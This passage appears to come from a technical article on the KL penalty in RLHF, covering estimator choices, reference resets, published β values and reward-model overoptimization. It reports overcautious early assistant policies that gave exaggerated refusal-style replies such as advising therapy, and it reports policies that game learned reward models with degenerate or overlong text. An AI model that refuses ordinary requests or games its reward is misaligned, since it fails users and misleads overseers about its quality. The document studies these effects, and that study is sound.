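| Exact KL | 0.55 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.55 |
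| k1 in the loss | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.55 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.15 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.40 |

The two entries for k3 add up to the exact figure because each placement computes one of the two parts. The result for k2 is correct even though its value is biased, because differentiating half the squared log-ratio gives the log-ratio times ∇log π(y), which is what k1 contributes in the reward. Tang and Munos noted this in June 2025, and Liu and colleagues give a formal proof.

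Using k3 in the reward can push the policy away from the reference model. Suppose the policy gives B only 2% of the time, compared with the reference model's 10%. With k1, B receives a bonus, which raises its probability back toward 10%. But k3 is never negative, so it deducts 2.39β for B and almost nothing for A, and training makes B even rarer.

When the whole answer counts as a single choice, putting k3 in the loss makes training follow the gradient of KL(reference ‖ policy) instead of the intended KL(policy ‖ reference). Both divergences are zero when the policy matches the reference model, but they balance against reward differently. Tang and Munos give the formula for the optimum under KL(reference ‖ policy). In the earlier example with three answers scored 0, 1 and 3, the intended penalty at β = 1 leads to optimal probabilities of 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42. KL(reference ‖ policy) leads to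 0.23, 0.12 and 0.65, so the same β allows much more movement towards the top-scoring answer. For answers of many tokens, the token-level k3 loss does not match the gradient of either divergence exactly.

Liu and colleagues compare how hard the different versions push on a single token. With k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss, the push is proportional to the log-ratio. With k3 in the loss it is proportional to 1 − ρ. The two nearly agree when the policy and reference probabilities are close, but not otherwise:

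| Policy | Reference | Push with k1 in the reward | Push with k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.69 | −1.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | −6.2 | −499 |

A positive coefficient on a token in the loss gradient lowers the token's probability, and a negative one raises it. When the policy makes a token a thousand times more likely than the reference model does, which is the kind of drift the penalty is meant to restrain, the k3 loss pushes back about a seventh as strongly as it should. For tokens that the policy has almost stopped producing, the push is far too strong on the rare occasions when one is sampled.

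### The correction in DeepSeek-V3.2

Making several updates on one batch introduces a further error. After the first update, the answers come from an older policy, π_old, rather than the current policy, π, so an average over them uses the wrong distribution. The standard remedy is to weight each sample by π(y)/π_old(y). PPO's objective already contains this ratio, so a penalty in the reward is weighted automatically. GRPO's separate k3 term lacked this weight, as *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* pointed out in May 2025.

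DeepSeek adopted the correction for a released chat model. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), gives the estimator for each token as:

corrected k3 = ( π(y) / π_old(y) ) × ( ρ − 1 − log ρ )

Besides adjusting for old samples, the weight supplies the part of the gradient that k3 in the loss was missing. On the first update the weight equals 1, so it doesn't change the value of the penalty, but the software also differentiates the weight, which adds the value of k3 to the push on each token. For the token with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25, the uncorrected push of 0.50 plus a k3 of 0.19 gives 0.69. For the token with 0.1 and 0.2, −1.0 plus 0.31 gives −0.69. These totals equal k1, and the push of −499 in the table above shrinks to −6.2.

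According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the company made the change because tokens that were much less likely under the policy than under the reference model received unbounded weights, which led to noisy updates, worse samples and unstable training. The correction still works one token at a time, so the gradient still omits each token's effect on later ones.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes another fix, "k3+", which takes its value from k3 and its gradient from k2. The estimator is unbiased only when the samples come from the current policy.

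### Results from training runs

Tang and Munos tested how much these errors matter by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 7,500 maths problems, with a reward for matching the correct answer. At a β of 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient produced similar curves of reward against KL. They suggest this was because the policy stayed so close to the reference model that the two directions of KL were nearly equal. They then removed the reward and trained the 8-billion-parameter model only to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the KL, while k3 in the loss barely reduced it. Gradients that also included each token's effect on later tokens reduced the KL faster than either.

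In October 2025, Liu and colleagues released tests on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They used GRPO with about 7,300 maths problems, eight answers per problem and β = 0.5, and made only one update per batch so that old samples could not affect the result. With k1 in the loss, the training curves were almost indistinguishable from those with no penalty, as the theory predicts. Using either k2 or k3 in the loss restrained the policy and lowered its reward. k2 kept the policy's probabilities closer to the reference model's than k3 did, and rewards and answer lengths varied less with k2.

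The broadest comparison is by Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They began with a toy model that generates sequences of zeros and ones, for which they could calculate the exact gradient. Of the four combinations of k1 or k3 in the reward or the loss, only k1 in the reward had an unbiased gradient. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with each combination, at β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1:

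| | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Stable | Unstable in some runs |
| k3 | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Stable |

The instability with k1 in the loss also fits the theory, since the term adds only noise. Llama was more sensitive to it than Qwen and became unstable at three of the four β values.

k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss, the other stable option. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on maths tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which it had not trained on. Llama gained more on maths (16%) than on the science questions (4%). Shah and colleagues could not explain the advantage, as neither the policy's entropy nor its divergence from the reference model accounted for it. Adding k3 to both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient, also beat k3 in the loss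 alone.

In asynchronous training, the policy keeps updating while other machines generate answers with older weights. All four combinations are biased in this setting, but in tests, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss kept training stable where runs without a penalty became unstable.

All the reward-based runs in these three papers used verifiable rewards, mostly for maths. The penalty serves a different purpose with a learned reward model, which can be wrong about unusual text, and none of the runs measured how well each version serves that purpose. The results are good evidence that k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward are mistakes, but weaker evidence about how much k3 in the loss would harm a preference-trained chat model.

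### Fixed and adaptive β

The simplest approach is to choose β before training and leave it alone. Ziegler and colleagues did this for summarization, with β = 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For their style tasks they chose a target KL instead, 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for positive text, and adjusted β during training to reach it. They did this mainly to make runs comparable, since a fixed β does not fix the final divergence. The controller computes a relative error, clips it and changes β in proportion:

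e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

If the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9, the error is 0.5. Clipping reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the KL is 5.4, the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1%. Because β changes by at most 2% at a time, doubling it takes at least 35 adjustments. That is fast enough for a run of two million continuations in batches of 1,024, which has about 1,950 batches.

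Adaptive control later fell out of use, and the experiments by Tang and Munos, Liu and colleagues, and Shah and colleagues all keep β constant within each run. The reasons are probably practical. A developer training one model has less need to match its divergence to that of other runs. The controller also still needs tuning, because someone has to choose the target, and a sensible target depends on the length of the answers. Ten nats is 0.42 nats per token over 24 tokens, but only 0.01 over 1,000 tokens.

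A controller also changes the objective during training. The KL starts at zero, well below any target, so β falls by 2% at each adjustment until the KL has risen most of the way to the target. If that takes 100 adjustments, β drops to 13% of its starting value. With a fixed β, the objective stays the same and has the known optimum π⋆.

### Clipping the log-ratio

Some implementations also cap the log-ratio so that a few extreme samples cannot dominate an update. With a threshold τ, any log-ratio above τ counts as τ, and any below −τ counts as −τ. This differs from PPO's clipping, which restricts how far an update can move the policy. The cap limits the size of the penalty, so it can weaken the restraint on the policy. If the cap applies to whole answers at τ = 10, an answer with a log-ratio of 50 gets the same penalty as one with a log-ratio of 10.

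Tang, Chen and He (2026) analyse this trade-off in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. A lower threshold reduces the sampling noise in an estimate of the objective, but it introduces a bias that collecting more samples doesn't remove. They derive an upper bound on the combined error and find the threshold that minimizes that bound. For a given sample size, this threshold clips a fixed fraction of the samples, and the fraction shrinks as the sample size grows. With four answers per prompt and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 14% for 1,000 prompts and 1.4% for 100,000. The rule minimizes a worst-case bound for evaluating a policy, so it is only a rough guide to what works best in training.

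### The cost of the reference model

The penalty requires a second, frozen language model, called the reference model, which is usually as large as the policy. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter reference model takes 14 gigabytes of memory. The policy needs several times as much because training also stores its gradients and the optimizer's running averages.

The reference model adds a modest amount of computation. The policy has to generate its answers one token at a time, but the reference model can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel. As a rule of thumb, processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so the reference model adds about a third to the computation for one training pass over the answers. Its weights never change, so the software can store its log-probabilities and reuse them for every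 update on the batch. With four passes per batch, as in Ziegler and colleagues' set-up, the addition falls to about 8% of the training computation, not counting generation.

The reference model accounts for a larger share of the overhead in newer pipelines. GRPO has no value network, and a verifiable reward needs no reward model, so the reference model may be the only large network in memory besides the policy. Shah and colleagues list lower memory use among the reasons some recent work gives for dropping the penalty.

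## Penalty settings in published training pipelines

Few developers have published the β behind an assistant that people used. The values below come from the developers' own papers:

| Assistant | Algorithm | β | Unit of reward | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | PPO | 0.02 | Raw reward-model score | SFT model trained for this purpose |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | PPO | 0.001 | Raw reward-model score | Model at the start of reinforcement learning |
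| Llama 2-Chat, 7B and 13B (Meta, 2023) | Rejection sampling, then PPO | 0.01 | Standardized score | "Original policy" |
| Llama 2-Chat, 34B and 70B | Rejection sampling, then PPO | 0.005 | Standardized score | "Original policy" |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | DPO | 0.1 | No separate reward | SFT model of each round |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) | GRPO | 0.001 | Score standardized within each group of answers | Latest policy, copied every 400 steps |

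The largest β is 100 times the smallest, but a higher number in this table does not always mean a stronger penalty, because the units and algorithms differ.

### InstructGPT's sweep of β

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and Ouyang and colleagues report a β of 0.02 for all three sizes. Each run lasted 256,000 episodes, where an episode is one answer to one prompt. There were about 31,000 distinct prompts, so the policy answered each one roughly eight times.

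The reference was the SFT model from which reinforcement learning started. OpenAI trained it separately from the SFT model that served as a baseline in its human evaluations. The baseline trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. It began to overfit after the first, but people still preferred the answers of models trained for longer. The reference trained for two epochs, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. OpenAI also tried a single epoch, and pretraining shares of 0% and 50%. The 10% mix stood out, although the final policies did not seem very sensitive to the choice. An overfitted model would probably make a poor reference, because it gives low probability to sensible answers that differ from the demonstrations, and the penalty would then discourage those answers.

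To find a good β, OpenAI trained models with different values and had people rate their answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Models trained with β = 0 and β = 2 both got poor ratings. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

The formula for the optimal policy explains the failure at β = 2. For a three-to-one preference, the optimum at that setting multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by only 3^0.5, or 1.7, so the policy can hardly improve on the reference. At β = 0.02 the factor is 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³. A policy at that optimum would give almost only the top-scoring answers. InstructGPT's training must have stopped far short of it, so the good ratings at 0.02 depend on the length of the run as well as on β.

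The failure at β = 0 is more informative, because these runs already had a second restraint. OpenAI also trained the policy to predict ordinary pretraining text between PPO updates, and the KL penalty was still needed. The penalty could not replace the pretraining text either, since even β = 2 did not repair the losses on standard benchmarks that the text was there to fix. The sweep used one family of models and one training recipe, so 0.01 to 0.02 is not a general recommendation. The sweep is still unusually good evidence because human raters judged the result, while many later comparisons of β rely on automated scores.

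### Anthropic's near-zero coefficient

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant that Anthropic built before it released Claude. Crowdworkers used the assistant, but the public did not. Its largest version had 52 billion parameters. The researchers set the KL penalty coefficient to 0.001. They thought the penalty had very little effect during most of training and "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

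In Anthropic's training, the policy's KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so with a β of 0.001 the penalty stayed below 0.1 points. Anthropic used the raw reward-model score, in which a gap of 0.1 means that people would choose the better answer about 52.5% of the time. At 100 nats, InstructGPT's β of 0.02 would deduct 2 points, a gap at which people would choose the better answer 88% of the time.

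These two values are about as comparable as published coefficients get, since both companies used PPO, raw scores and a penalty inside the reward. Yet they differ by a factor of 20, and Anthropic's remark is hard to reconcile with the poor ratings OpenAI got at β = 0. The reward models may explain some of the discrepancy. OpenAI's had 6 billion parameters and Anthropic's largest had 52 billion, and Bai and colleagues found that larger ones were harder for the policy to exploit. Anthropic also updated its reward models roughly every week with comparisons of the latest policies' answers, which made them more accurate on the kind of text the policy was producing. The learning rates and stopping points differed too. OpenAI's result deserves more weight because OpenAI measured the effect of removing the penalty, whereas Anthropic's remark is worded as a guess, but that result does not show that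 Anthropic's models would have become worse without the penalty.

Anthropic also used a different reference model. It skipped SFT on human-written answers and started reinforcement learning from a model made by context distillation, which trains a model to respond as it would if a fixed set of instructions and examples came before the conversation. Each week, Anthropic trained a new policy instead of continuing to train the last one. Drift therefore did not build up across rounds, even though each new policy learned from a reward model whose training data included earlier policies' answers.

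### Llama 2-Chat: rejection sampling, then PPO

*Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2-Chat, which Meta trained as new human comparisons came in. The first four used only rejection sampling, in which the model generates several answers to each prompt and the developers fine-tune on the one the reward model scores highest. Meta sampled answers from the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on the best ones. After the fourth version, Meta ran PPO on top of the rejection-sampled model.

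Rejection sampling needs no KL penalty because the method itself limits the divergence. Picking the best of N answers cannot make any answer more than N times as likely as it was before, so the KL divergence from the sampling model is at most log N, or 4.6 nats for N = 100. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers only approximates this best-of-N distribution, and the limit applies to a single round, because later rounds sampled from models that had already moved away from the starting model.

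For the PPO stage, Meta set β to 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the 34B and 70B models, and did not explain why it halved the value for the larger models. Meta said the penalty helped keep training stable and reduced reward hacking, in which the policy scores well with the reward model but poorly with people. Meta also "whitened" the reward model's scores, which normally means standardizing them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, partly so that they would balance properly with the penalty. At β = 0.01, a KL divergence of 100 nats therefore lowers the reward by one standard deviation, whatever the reward model's original scale.

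The objective measures drift from the "original policy". PPO started from the rejection-sampling model, and if that model was also the reference, the penalty did not count the changes made by rejection sampling. In many multi-stage pipelines, the KL penalty likewise covers only the stage in which it appears, so the model can diverge little from that stage's reference and still be far from the first SFT model.

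Meta ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations of 512 answers each, or about 100,000 to 200,000 answers in total, and used results on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. Early stopping also limits drift, and with coefficients this small, it may have done so as much as the penalty did.

### Llama 3: DPO with extra safeguards

For Llama 3, Meta tried PPO again but chose DPO. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks. Meta set β to 0.1. DPO multiplies log-ratios by β to get implied rewards, so at 0.1 the preferred answer's log-ratio must be 10 nats above the rejected one's for an implied reward gap of one point.

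Meta added two safeguards to the standard DPO loss, so β was not the only restraint, as with InstructGPT. First, it excluded formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends an answer, from the loss. These tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once. Meta had noticed that including them could make models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Second, it added the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answers, with a weight of 0.2, which keeps their probability from falling as it can under the DPO loss alone.

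Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds, each consisting of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by DPO. The reference model in DPO is normally the model the stage starts from, here that round's SFT model. Earlier Llama 3 models generated much of the SFT data, and a reward model selected the best of 10 to 30 answers to each prompt. Changes from one round could therefore pass through the data into the next round's reference, and no term in the loss measured the distance from the first round's reference.

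A β that works for one dataset can fail on another, even with the same model. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a research project and not a product, used DPO to train Llama 3.3 70B on several sets of preferences. A β of 0.05 worked for all but the set that favoured "self-expression values". On that set, the model collapsed into counting (1, 2, 3 and so on) or repeating itself at the end of its answers, and the researchers had to raise β to 0.2.

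### DeepSeek-R1: a moving reference

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that writes a long chain of thought before its answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also covers R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model, with no SFT, so its first reference was the pretrained model. DeepSeek trained both models with GRPO and a KL coefficient of 0.001, and replaced the reference with a copy of the current policy every 400 steps. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps and so used 26 references in succession.

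DeepSeek replaced the reference because, over thousands of training steps, a policy can move far from its starting point, and a fixed reference would increasingly hold it back. Replacing it was a compromise between stability and room to explore. DeepSeek also loosened the clipping limit. In the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, it set the clipping range ε to 10, compared with 0.2 for InstructGPT and Llama 2-Chat. A token's probability could rise to 11 times its old value before clipping took effect, and the lower limit of 1 − 10 could never apply, since a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. DeepSeek found that lower values of ε cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance.

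Most of this training used verifiable rewards. DeepSeek used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second reinforcement learning stage, because longer training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek does not restate β for this stage but says it kept most of the first stage's settings, so β was probably still 0.001. If the batch size of 512 also carried over, the policy generated about 205,000 answers in those 400 steps, including answers to reasoning problems. That is close to the totals for InstructGPT and the longest Llama 2-Chat runs. All three developers combined a small β with fairly short training on learned preferences.

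The second stage raised R1's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 62.1 to 87.6 and on ArenaHard, another automated benchmark of chat answers, from 75.6 to 92.3. Scores on maths and code rose less. The chat gains may overstate the improvement people would notice, because the helpfulness reward model learned from 66,000 pairs that another model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, had judged using ArenaHard's prompt format.

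### What a reset does to total drift

After a reset, the KL divergence from the reference is zero again, however far the policy has travelled. The formula for the optimal policy shows what this allows. If the first round reaches its optimum, the policy is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Making that policy the new reference and training to the optimum again multiplies by exp(r(y)/β) a second time. After k rounds, the result is:

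π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp( k × r(y) / β )

This is the optimum for a single round with a coefficient of β/k. In the earlier example with three answers scored 0, 1 and 3, a first round at β = 1 gives probabilities of 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42. A second round gives 0.03, 0.08 and 0.89, which is the single-round optimum for β = 0.5. The KL from each round's own reference is 0.68 nats in the first round and 0.49 in the second. These sum to 1.17 nats, but the final policy is 2.37 nats from the original reference, so a developer who logs only the KL from the current reference cannot work out the divergence from the original.

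With enough rounds, the policy approaches the optimum for training without a penalty. If each of R1-Zero's 26 rounds with a coefficient of 0.001 had reached its optimum, together they would correspond to a single round with a coefficient of about 0.00004. The comparison is rough because GRPO's standardized rewards and its estimator change the optimum, and 400 steps per round are probably too few to reach it.

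*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports RLHF experiments in which resetting the reference model worked better than using a lower β from the start. The researchers also compared resets with a schedule that kept the original reference and lowered the coefficient to β/i in round i, so that both methods had the same optimum in each round. They attribute the advantage of resets to the penalty keeping each round close to the good region found in the previous one. In a test on a 1-billion-parameter summarization model, longer intervals between resets gave a better trade-off between divergence and a "gold" reward that stood in for true quality.

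Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for resets. In their worst-case example, a β small enough to permit a high reward was too weak to prevent a stall. With resets, β can be large. Each round makes a modest improvement that is easy to learn, and the rounds together still reach the maximum. They prove this only for simplified policies that adjust a linear layer on top of fixed features. DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001 is small, so its recipe resembles the theory only loosely.

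The theorem is about maximizing whatever reward the developer supplies. That is the goal for a maths problem with a reliable answer check, but the maximum of a learned reward model may be an answer that the model scores far too highly. A fixed reference at least keeps a penalty on moving towards that answer. Resets therefore suit verifiable rewards better than preference rewards, unless the developer also updates the reward model between rounds or stops early.

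### Other recent recipes that keep the penalty

DeepSeek kept a KL term in V3.2, with the corrected estimator described earlier. Huang and colleagues name ProRL, a 2025 recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, as another that resets the reference. They also count the method behind the 2025 Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as an implicit version of the same idea. Methods of this kind have no separate penalty term. They fit the policy's log-ratio to the reward by squared error:

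loss = ( r(x, y) − b(x) − β × log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] )²

The baseline b(x) estimates β × log Z(x), the part of the reward that is the same for every answer to a prompt. If the estimate is exact, the loss is zero at the penalized optimum π⋆. One common choice is the average reward, which is close to β × log Z(x) when β is large. In the three-answer example, the reference model's average reward is 0.40, while β × log Z is 0.46 at β = 5 and 0.87 at β = 1. Strong regularization with frequent resets therefore also makes this baseline more accurate.

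Some other recent recipes drop the penalty altogether.

### Why the values are not comparable

Differences in reward scale are the most obvious obstacle to comparing β across pipelines. One point of reward is a unit of log-odds in InstructGPT and a standard deviation in Llama 2-Chat. GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt separately, dividing them by their standard deviation. If 8 of 16 answers to a problem are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the gap between a right and a wrong answer grows from 1 to 2. If only one answer is correct, the gap grows to about 4. The same β is therefore about half as strong, relative to the reward, on the harder problem.

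Answer length matters when the penalty is a sum over tokens. InstructGPT's answers could have at most about 1,000 tokens, whereas R1's could have 32,768. If a policy drifts by 0.01 nats per token, a 300-token answer accumulates 3 nats and a 30,000-token answer accumulates 300, so with the penalty in the reward, the same β penalizes the long answer 100 times as much. DeepSeek gives this as a drawback of PPO's penalty, because it can discourage the long chains of thought that reasoning models need. GRPO's original version averages the penalty over an answer's tokens, which removes most of the dependence on length. Its k3 estimator also allows more drift of some kinds at the same β.

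A finished model's KL divergence from its reference model would be easier to compare across pipelines than β, because divergence in nats does not depend on the reward scale. Readers would still need to know the answer length and which reference model was used. Anthropic published a rare example, a divergence "typically" below 100 nats, but this figure is a typical upper limit, not a final measurement.

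### What developers do not disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published a β, a reference model or a reset schedule for their current GPT, Claude and Gemini models. It is not publicly known whether they use a KL penalty at all, or only in some stages. The InstructGPT and Anthropic values, 0.02 and 0.001, date from 2022 and come from training on short answers with a single reward model and one stage of PPO. Newer pipelines have many stages, much longer outputs and a large share of verifiable rewards, so using either value for a 2026 model would be guesswork.

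## What the penalty does against reward-model exploitation

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a policy that maximizes only a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. Training makes such errors more common because it raises the probability of any high-scoring answer, including answers the reward model overrates.

Reward models make some errors even on text close to their training data. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They had labelers improve some summaries with small edits. When an edit also shortened the summary, the larger reward model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges. A policy can exploit such a bias toward length by writing longer summaries.

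Reward models can make large errors further from their training data. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote an answer about US elections that claimed to rely on a Google search and contained subtle mistakes. They report that their reward models strongly preferred it to an answer that admitted not knowing. The reward models were trained only on text written by language models, which may explain their error on a human-written answer.

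Bai and colleagues also looked for exploitation during training. They split their comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained policies against one reward model while scoring them with the other. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other, so the policy was getting part of its reward from that model's quirks. The test can't detect errors that both halves of the data produce, so it probably understates the problem.

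### Samples from a policy with no penalty

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 without a KL penalty to continue passages from novels. The reward was the log-odds that a text is positive, as estimated by their classifier, trained on Amazon reviews. In the samples they published, the policy wrote the same continuation after three quite different passages: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Its average score was about +8, which corresponds to an estimated probability of 99.97% that the text is positive.

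In a second run, Ziegler and colleagues used an entropy bonus in place of the penalty. That policy reached the same average score with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". The KL penalty combines an entropy bonus with a reward for text that the reference model finds likely, so this result suggests that the reward for likely text keeps the output readable.

The reward in these runs measured only sentiment, and a reward model for chat would probably score such gibberish poorly. Lambert describes exploitation of chat reward models as long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful, or rare tokens that the policy repeats because they trigger a flaw in the reward model.

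### Human preference rises and then falls

Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect with human judges. They used PPO to train several summarization policies against one early reward model, varying β so that some policies moved much further from the reference policy than others. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones that Reddit users had written for their own posts.

People liked the summaries more after light optimization. As the KL increased further, their preference peaked and then fell, while the reward model kept predicting improvement. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences. One policy had a KL of 250 nats. If it kept to the task's limit of fewer than 48 tokens per summary, it averaged more than 5 nats per token. At that average, a typical token was over 150 times more likely under the policy than under the reference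 model.

Researchers call this pattern overoptimization. Lambert describes it as a recurring problem in RLHF runs, where the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. It differs from ordinary overfitting to the training prompts because the reward model's scores also improve on new prompts, so adding more prompts would not fix it.

Anthropic saw a version of this in its assistant, where many early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had overtrained for harmlessness and undertrained for helpfulness. Refusals are easy to learn and score well on harmful requests, and the comparison data contained little information about better responses. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness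 prompts.

### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues observed that the reward-model score rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence for much of training. Under that relationship, doubling the gain in reward takes four times the KL.

The explanation is that a small change to the policy alters the reward in proportion to its size, but alters the KL in proportion to its square. Suppose the reference model gives two answers with equal probability, and answer B scores one point more than answer A:

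| Probability of B | Gain in average reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The KL starts out flat because its minimum, zero, is at the reference model. The average reward has no minimum or maximum there, since nobody has yet optimized the reference model for this reward. Bai and colleagues inferred that most of their training stayed in the region where this approximation holds. They also suggested, more tentatively, that training in this region mostly selects among behaviours the model already has, and that the line might be an upper limit on the reward available at a given KL.

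The relation can also hold for large changes. If the scores of the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy π⋆ raises the average score by σ²/β at a KL of σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives:

gain in reward = σ × √(2 × KL)

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that no policy can gain more reward than this at a given KL when rewards are normally distributed. If rewards have heavier tails, a policy can exceed this ceiling. Because the ceiling limits only reward, a policy can also reach it on the reward model's score while true quality falls.

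### An experiment with a "gold" reward model

Plotting true quality against KL in detail takes far more human judgments than most projects can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they trained policies against the proxies and used the gold model to measure how true quality changed.

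They optimized with PPO and with best-of-n sampling. The PPO runs mostly used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and, except in one experiment, had no KL penalty. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model's weights unchanged. It generates n answers from the reference model and selects the one with the highest proxy score.

The KL divergence of best-of-n has a simple formula. For any answer, let u be the fraction of the reference model's answers that score lower. The answer wins if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the answer's probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL is the average log of that factor over winning answers, and since log u averages −1/n for a winner, it comes to:

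KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

Gao and colleagues use this formula for all their best-of-n results. The derivation assumes no two samples tie, so for real models the formula gives an upper bound on the KL. For example, if the reference model always wrote the same answer, choosing among 16 copies would give a KL of zero, but the formula would give 1.84.

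### The fitted laws

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL, Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the gain in gold score well:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data separately for each method. The paper calls them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. The constant a describes how quickly quality improves at first, and b describes how quickly the improvement wears off. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The reinforcement learning gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at 2.7 times that distance, which is 7.4 times the KL.

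Both formulas describe data and have no theoretical derivation. The one for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the reference model, where it implies an infinite slope. The best-of-n formula was more strictly tested, since the researchers chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores, mainly because the coefficient *b* shrank smoothly as they grew. For reinforcement learning, the same value of the coefficient *a* fitted all proxy sizes. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at nearly the same KL.

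Gao and colleagues relate these results to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Two effects may be at work. In the milder one, the proxy score equals the true score plus random noise, so selecting for high proxy scores also selects for noise that happens to be positive. If the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is real. The true score then rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls.

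The observed fall must therefore have another cause. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute it to answers outside the proxy's training data, where the patterns it learned no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. In other experiments with InstructGPT's set-up, the researchers had seen optimized policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

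### The penalty acted like early stopping

In one experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL, runs with a penalty got a higher proxy score than runs without one. This agrees with the theory, since the penalized optimum has the smallest possible KL for its reward. But gold scores at a given KL were the same with or without the penalty, so the extra proxy score didn't reflect better quality. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, but stopping an unpenalized run early would also have kept the KL smaller.

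The square-root relation helps to explain how β sets the stopping point. If the proxy reward grows as c × √KL, the penalized objective is c × √KL − β × KL, which is highest at:

KL = ( c / (2β) )²

With c = 1, training would settle at 25 nats for β = 0.1 and at 625 nats for β = 0.02. For β = 0.001, the value Anthropic used, the formula gives 250,000 nats, which no practical run would reach. At such a small β, the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the policy moves.

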